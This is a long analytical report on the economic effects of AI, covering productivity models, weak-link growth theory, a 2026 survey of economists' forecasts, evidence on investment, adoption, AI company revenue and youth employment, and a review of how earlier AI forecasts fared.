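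In November 2025, Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* applied much the same method to 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task had taken and how long a professional would have needed without AI, and it put the average time saving at about 80%. If every American firm adopted AI of that quality over ten years, and AI never improved, TFP would grow 1.1 percentage points a year faster. Labour productivity, which also benefits from the extra investment that follows, would grow 1.8 points a year faster.

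The estimated 80% time saving is probably too high, since Claude had no data on the time people later spent checking and correcting its work. Controlled trials have found smaller savings, and in some cases AI slowed people down. In January 2026, Anthropic allowed for failed tasks, which cut the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. It also repeated the original estimate with a million conversations and got 1.8 again. This is weak confirmation, because Anthropic had to decide how rare a task could be and still count, and it chose the cut-off that reproduced its earlier result. Counting nearly every task would have given about 5 points.

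Replacing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows which of them matter. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Input changed | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| AI saves 80% of labour cost, not 27% | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| Firms use AI on all the work it can affect, not 23% | 9.1% | 0.9 points |
| AI can affect 50% of all work, not 20% | 23% | 2.1 points |

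The biggest change comes from how widely firms use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to rise slowly. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. It models 65 American industries and finds that AI could add as much as 0.9 points a year over the next decade, which happens to match the third row.

Even the case in the last row would only about double the American economy's usual growth. But the rule works best for small changes to existing tasks, and it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses such effects in a single sentence. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on computation-heavy deep learning, a much milder change than automating all research. The objection is fair, and it matters a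 great deal here because people who expect AI to transform the economy expect much of that change to come from faster research.

### Work that AI can't do

Hulten's theorem is also of little use for predicting what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some tasks and remains useless at others. Suppose every patient at a clinic needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing, and the staff work a total of 100 hours a day, so they can treat 50 patients. If AI does all the diagnosis and the doctors switch to nursing, the clinic can treat 100 patients a day, but no more, however good the AI gets.

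When tasks must be done in fixed proportions like this, automating a share *a* of the work can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Automating half the work can at most double output, and automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold. These limits assume that people whose work AI takes over can do the work that remains; if the doctors can't nurse, the clinic still treats only 50 patients.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth is limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, one of the three, calls such tasks *weak links*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of the computer on an ordinary desk, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because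 computing was only one of the things the work required.

Most real tasks are not in strictly fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, allow for some flexibility with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

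(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that work that can be done remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% if σ is 0.5.

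These gains look small partly because the formula keeps the workers and machines in the rest of the economy the same, so half the workforce, by value, would have nothing to do. If they all moved into the remaining work and were as useful there as the workers and machines already doing it, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and the gains would be much larger.

| Elasticity (σ) | GDP gain if displaced workers do nothing | GDP gain if they all move to other work |
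|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

The last column is generous, since an accountant can't do the work of a surgeon or a crane. Still, with σ at 0.3, extra growth is about 1.7% a year for a decade in one column and 6% in the other. How quickly people can retrain, and whether they want the remaining jobs, could therefore matter as much as how good the AI is.

### When the limit loosens

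The limit also depends on what people buy. If nursing care becomes expensive compared with everything AI makes, some families will buy less of it and more of something else. Filippucci and colleagues find that slow-growing industries hold back total growth only slightly if demand can shift enough, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. But people can't easily give up some things, such as surgery or roof repairs.

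AI can also help with the weak links. An electrician who gets good advice from an AI still does the wiring, but may finish it sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. As a bottleneck gets more expensive, companies have more to gain from removing it, so they should direct their research there. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as an extra workforce that companies can expand by investing, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about labour that can be built. However, Coey doesn't build the alternative model, so these are good reasons for doubt but not a competing forecast.

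The limit rises fastest as automation nears completion. Going from 90% automation to 99% raises it from ten times the original output to 100 times, and full automation removes this limit. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Most of these need a body or a person's presence, so the limit depends on robots at least as much as on language models.

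Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation gradually spreading to more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving relative to people at the average pace since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive, with incomes in the model reaching infinity around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

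Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are informative whichever forecast is right. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of the TFP growth they achieved by 2023, so better machines for the same tasks would have added little. This suggests that AI's effect on growth will depend mainly on how many new kinds of work it can do, and less on how well it does mathematics or programming. But nobody has a good record of which tasks firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and their simulations are subject to the same uncertainty.

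AI could change society a great deal even if GDP grew slowly. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors and greatly raise living standards while weak links kept total growth low. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner, because an economy needs nearly all its links to work before it gets the full gain from AI, while an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at programming could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory before AI had changed most of the economy.

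### A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

The models leave a wide range of outcomes open. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took about eight hours. The researchers approached 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists who took part came from their list of the most prominent ones, so the economists surveyed may not represent their profession well.

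Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
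- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person is today. METR found that recent models can finish week-long programming tasks about half the time. By that standard, this doesn't yet fulfil the moderate scenario, but it is a long way towards it with four years to go.

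On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. AI experts (industry and policy groups combined) gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a total of 62%, compared with 61% for economists.

Yet economists' median forecast for American growth, taking all their beliefs about AI into account, was 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. That is barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years, though higher than most official and private forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast came close to 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

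| Group | Growth 2045–49, overall forecast | Growth 2025–29, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | Participation 2030, rapid scenario | Participation 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

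Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. An ageing population would lower it even without AI. Economists forecast a fall by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of it, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. In the same scenario, the American economy in 2050 is 25% larger than in economists' overall forecast.

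The growth figures for 2025–29 are a poor guide to the effects of very capable AI, since they average over five years that end before the scenario's deadline. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative, because firms would have had at least 14 years to adopt AI that can do most work. Economists still expect growth of only 3.5% in that period.

Economists explaining their forecasts most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Others mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by the group that helped run it, adds that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. This last argument is weak because the scenario is also unprecedented.

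The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. For the rapid scenario, economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%. Their pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters broadly agree about the economics but differ over how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues took each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They fitted a probability curve to each set and worked out what the economist must expect if the rapid scenario doesn't happen. They then pooled the curves and split the variation in forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts.

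| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from the uncertainty each economist reports. The rest is disagreement among economists, nearly all of it about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy rather than how soon that capability will arrive. The pattern is the same for 2050, and for participation and inequality.

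If this is right, better measurements of AI will not do much to reduce disagreement among economists. Someone who expects adoption to take decades can accept all of METR's time horizons without changing their growth forecast. One early sign of this is that a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the main survey had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

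Among the better-known forecasters, Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly about when AI will be able to do whole jobs, so evidence on capability could narrow their disagreement. That evidence can't settle Kokotajlo's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, which is about what happens once AI can do those jobs.

The 0.3% depends on how much the economists think capability affects growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If growth is about one percentage point faster in that scenario than otherwise, the 13-point gap between those probabilities changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If the rapid scenario meant growth of 30%, the same gap would change it by about 3.7 points. So the decomposition shows that timing matters little among people who expect modest effects, but that result can't be extended to people who expect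 explosive growth.

A smaller problem is that the researchers asked for full ranges only overall and in the rapid scenario, so they had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Any disagreement about which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about effects. Economists differed widely on this, but they expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so correcting the problem would probably move only one or two percentage points of the total from disagreement about effects to disagreement about which scenario is likely.

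### Whether respondents took the rapid scenario at face value

A more serious criticism is that respondents may not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. Growth of 3.5% seems strangely low for a world where AI and robots outperform people at most work. By the fixed-proportions rule, an economy becomes 25% larger if AI takes over a fifth of the work and the displaced workers find other work. The economists seem to have pictured something closer to that than to the scenario they read.

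Some of their other answers point the same way. In the rapid scenario, economists expected white-collar workers to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same share as in 2025, and unemployment to be 6%. They expected people to use generative AI in only 24% of their working hours in 2030. Superforecasters expected that share to be only 33% in 2050, about two decades after AI had become as cheap and reliable as the people it would help.

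Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario tended to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Physical tasks are among the weak links that are hardest to remove, so even a modest change in the assumed progress of robotics could make a large difference to growth.

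The same answers also fit a considered belief that adoption is slow. Economists estimated that workers used generative AI for about 3% of their hours in 2024, so 24% in 2030 would be a sevenfold rise in six years. They expected 62% by 2050. Work that AI does entirely alone wouldn't appear in these figures. In their written explanations, respondents mostly discussed adoption, infrastructure and politics, which the researchers take as a sign that they understood the scenarios in broadly the same way.

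The scenario's wording may explain some of the caution, because it requires AI only to match the cost of a human worker, not undercut it. An employer who replaces a paralegal with an equally expensive AI saves nothing, and under Hulten's theorem the productivity gain is close to zero. The large gains would come later, as AI became cheaper and companies built far more AI workers than there had ever been paralegals. Economists who took the scenario literally, without assuming these later gains, could reasonably have forecast moderate growth.

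The survey can't separate these explanations because it specified AI's capability but left respondents to guess at adoption and cost. A follow-up could specify all three. If economists were told that AI already did half of all work at a tenth of the present cost and they still forecast growth of 3.5%, slow adoption could not explain their forecast.

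## What AI had changed by late 2026

The economists in Karger's survey had to guess how firms would respond to AI. By late 2026 there were almost four years of data on what firms had done since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The broadest official review is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It finds large effects on investment, AI companies' revenue and the prices of some goods, but only small ones on jobs and productivity. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

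### Spending on AI

Companies in the United States spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That is about 2.5% of GDP, more than they spent on telecoms and fibre-optic cable in the boom of the late 1990s. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Fed's model of the economy to estimate the effect of this spending. The estimate covers only spending above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and the paper assumes that 75% of it went on imports.

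Imports explain most of the result. When an American company buys a foreign-made server, the purchase adds to investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Only the remaining quarter of the extra spending adds to American output directly:

1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full model gives about the same answer. By the third quarter, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the data-centre boom, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Including the further spending encouraged by rising share prices brings the effect to 0.6% for GDP and 0.3 points for unemployment. Furman stresses that this is just one model, and that trade data suggest the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller.

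These figures measure demand, and they would be the same if nobody ever used the data centres. Using AI produces a gain when the same labour and capital yield more output. Suppose a firm pays $1 million for an AI service and its own sales don't change. The AI company's output rises by $1 million, but the customer spends $1 million more to produce the same amount, so GDP stays the same. If the service instead helps the customer sell $3 million more, GDP rises by $3 million. Furman's simulation leaves out all gains from using AI. He thinks these gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

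Such gains are hard to find in official statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, point out that the US national accounts, which the bureau compiles, have no line for AI. They tried to estimate AI's effect indirectly from industry data. In their main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

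The spending has also raised prices for people who don't use AI. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together, these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also thinks AI investment is adding to inflation (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). In a separate speech, he said the timing and size of any productivity gains were still uncertain.

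Higher inflation leads the Fed to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman's model implies that if the AI boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has warned of a slowdown with a "more notable rise in unemployment" if investors are disappointed (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). But he also thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep growth well above its long-run average.

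### How much firms use AI

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. In Denmark's official survey, the share rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because results depend heavily on who is surveyed and how the question is worded.

A firm counts as an AI user even if only a few of its staff use a chatbot, and only to tidy up their emails. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives and likewise found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives thought AI had already made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation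 and higher demand, with less from cutting costs.

The most detailed evidence on AI in the workplace comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, software development and customer support. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work, but only 28% used one every day, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

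Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking what the AI had written. This helps explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours, even among daily users. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. An employee who finishes a report by lunchtime and spends the afternoon on other work still works the same hours for the same pay. The firm may produce more, but the researchers could not measure that because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

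American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Fed study, compares industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in industries such as finance and information than in construction or hospitality, but the trends in both groups have been fairly steady. If AI were behind the recent improvement, the gap between their growth rates should be widening.

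### What AI companies earn

Revenue is a useful check on surveys because customers have to decide that a product is worth paying for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the *run rates* of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, which is equivalent to growing about 6.5-fold in a year.

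Total revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion, so $105 billion is equivalent to about 0.3% of GDP, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. But if revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach $945 billion by August 2028, equivalent to 2.8% of today's GDP.

Recent figures raise doubts about that. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, hardly more than the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July. The comparison is rough, because companies calculate run rates differently from audited revenue, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports slower growth. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, because it spent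 about $5 billion on short-term computing power. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times its annualised revenue.

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Insiders said existing customers had not increased their spending, and blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. But revenue had risen 50% between the second and third quarters, and two flat months at one company could mean that customers prefer a competitor. If the two companies' combined revenue also stopped growing for several quarters, that would be much stronger evidence of weaker demand.

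### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI affects jobs. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The first version, published in August 2025, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

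The August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The increase from 13% to 19% overstates the change because the two versions calculate the gap differently. By the newer measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

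Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample has grown by 6%. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, and have not dismissed more of them. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. They persist when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

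However, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for differences in education, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They present their results as an early warning and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

Other American data support this. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Rising interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which fits the timing of ChatGPT's release but also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the drop, since few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within months. Some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for another reason that arose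 at the same time.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, November 2026) reported that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. A reduction in hiring should produce this pattern, so the finding supports the payroll evidence, though again it doesn't establish that AI is responsible.

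A more direct test is whether the decline happens at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their data end in December 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now.

A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reached a different result. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each one with its own earlier growth trend. Relative to firms without AI, the adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. In occupations exposed to AI, it was 25% below. All of the overall decline was at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring. Larger adopters stayed on trend.

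The later data can explain only part of the difference between the two studies, because the gap Bonin and colleagues found was already substantial after two years. The studies also define adoption differently. A firm that reports using AI in an official survey may have changed its business more than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, since a small firm might adopt AI because it already plans to manage with fewer people. They find no visible effect on total Danish employment, and AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the extra job losses in exposed industries.

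The data therefore show no general decline in employment in either country, but the evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI has become stronger since 2025. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* still calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is fair for claims that AI is the cause, but several independent datasets now show that hiring of young people for these jobs has declined.

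### Where a few users are enough

National statistics can miss large changes when a few people with a powerful AI system can bring them about. A small team can solve a mathematical problem, break into a company's network or send thousands of tailored political messages, even if few firms have adopted AI. An assessment of these changes has to separate evidence of what AI can do from evidence of what people have done with it.

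AI can clearly solve hard problems in mathematics. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem in days, which Carollo and colleagues cite as an example of AI speeding up research directly. This is uncomfortable for young mathematicians, because a doctoral student may spend years on a single well-defined problem that is much easier. Mathematicians could spend more of their time choosing which questions to ask, since Ord finds little evidence that AI can do this well. But universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and permanent posts last for decades, so a fall in demand for human proofs could take years to reduce the number of academic jobs.

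Todd wrote in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities". Defenders can use the same capabilities, and OpenAI now describes cybersecurity as a significant commercial opportunity. Successful break-ins, repair costs and the time defenders have before attackers exploit a new flaw are better measures of harm than the number of attempted attacks, because AI makes it easy to launch attacks that fail. Data on all three are hard to collect, because many victims don't report attacks and may not know whether the attacker used AI.

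The gap between ability and effect is easier to test for persuasion. An experiment can randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot, then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. A difference would show that AI can persuade people who agreed to a conversation. A covert campaign must also reach people who didn't agree to one, hold their attention and compete with everything else they read. To show that a campaign changed public opinion, researchers would need to know who saw its messages and compare them with similar people who didn't, not just count the campaign's accounts or posts.

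### A lag or a lasting limit?

Small economic effects alongside fast growth in capability have two main interpretations. One is that large effects are coming but take time, as they did with electricity. The other is that something more permanent, such as unreliable agents or work that only people can do, will keep the effects small.

Carollo and colleagues favour the first. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the labour market change is still to come. The timing of the data supports this view. The Danish workplace survey covers the chatbots of 2024, and even the payroll data end in June 2026, only months after models became able to complete tasks that take an expert a working day. Firms that use AI lightly can't have gained much from it yet, however capable it is.

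In Humlum and Vestergaard's study, daily users earned no more after two years, even when they reported large time savings. About half of the Danish firms that had adopted AI said in the official survey that it had not yet been profitable. These findings are some evidence of lasting limits on AI's effect, but a delay in its benefits would produce the same figures at first.

National productivity figures will settle the question quickly only if the change is huge. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, thinks it is extraordinarily hard to identify a lasting shift while it is happening, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026). To illustrate why, suppose quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, typically differs from its average by 2.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. For a lasting rise of *d* points to be twice as large as the uncertainty in the average,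 statisticians need roughly this many quarters:

n = (2 × 2.5 ÷ *d*)²

A one-point rise would take 25 quarters, more than six years, to detect. A two-point rise would take about a year and a half, and a five-point rise would take a single quarter. So national data for 2027 could reveal the start of explosive growth, but not a modest gain. More detailed data should be informative sooner.

| Data | Published | Expected if effects are delayed | Expected if limits last |
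|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Every two weeks | Keeps rising, including among small firms | Levels off while most firms still don't use it |
| Employment by age and exposure (Stanford and ADP) | Monthly | Changes spread beyond young workers | Changes stay confined to a few groups |
| Productivity by industry | Quarterly | Exposed industries pull further ahead | The gap between industries stays the same |
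| AI companies' revenue | Quarterly, for listed companies | Existing customers spend more each year | Spending per customer stops growing |
| Studies that follow individual firms | Often a year or more after the events | Early adopters eventually produce more per worker | Early adopters gain little after several years |

The employment figures come from a dashboard described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). The first official estimate of fourth-quarter 2026 GDP should appear around the end of January 2027, and productivity figures usually follow within a few weeks. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, should publish its full-year accounts by the spring.

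The comparison between industries is probably the most useful of the frequent measures, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once. Its weakness is that the industries exposed to AI were already growing faster. Studies of individual firms would be better evidence but take longer. The Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 will have used it for five years by the end of 2028. If they still produce no more per worker than similar firms without it, it will be hard to believe that the gains are merely delayed. Firms that adopted the far more capable agents of late 2026 would need a separate, later test.

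None of these data would give much warning if, as Cotra fears, companies used their best systems mainly for their own research.

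## How earlier forecasts did, and what a wide range of dates implies

It will take years to learn whether AI's economic effects are small because they are delayed or because something permanent limits them. Governments and companies have to plan before then, so they rely on forecasts. The target dates of many forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 have now passed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October. Nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

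| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
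| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

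Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in August 2025 for an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical member missed by more than he did.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. Todd counts OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem as such a result, and AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

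Todd also blames the way he extended trends. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2% to 32% in two years, but one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%. The two patterns are almost impossible to tell apart when a benchmark is new, and he had not fully appreciated that progress was closer to doubling.

*AI 2027*, which many readers took for an extreme scenario, did better than most of the forecasts. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It lists public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error, because the survey chosen to measure it showed no increase. It also expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security that the scenario gives its fictional company by mid-2026. However, the same people wrote the scenario and the update, and they had dropped some older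 predictions from the comparison.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

### How much the record proves

Seven misses in the same direction may be little more evidence of bias than one miss if the questions are related. Suppose a forecaster is as likely to be too low as too high on each of seven questions. The chance of being too low on all seven is 1 in 128 if the questions are unrelated, but 1 in 2 if the answers all depend on the same underlying fact.

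Todd's explanation of his errors suggests that the questions were closely related. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last, which pushed benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all above expectations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in that earlier period too, superforecasters most of all, and language models beat expectations on three well-known benchmarks. Seeing the same error in two periods is better evidence of bias than seeing it in one, though two is still a small number.

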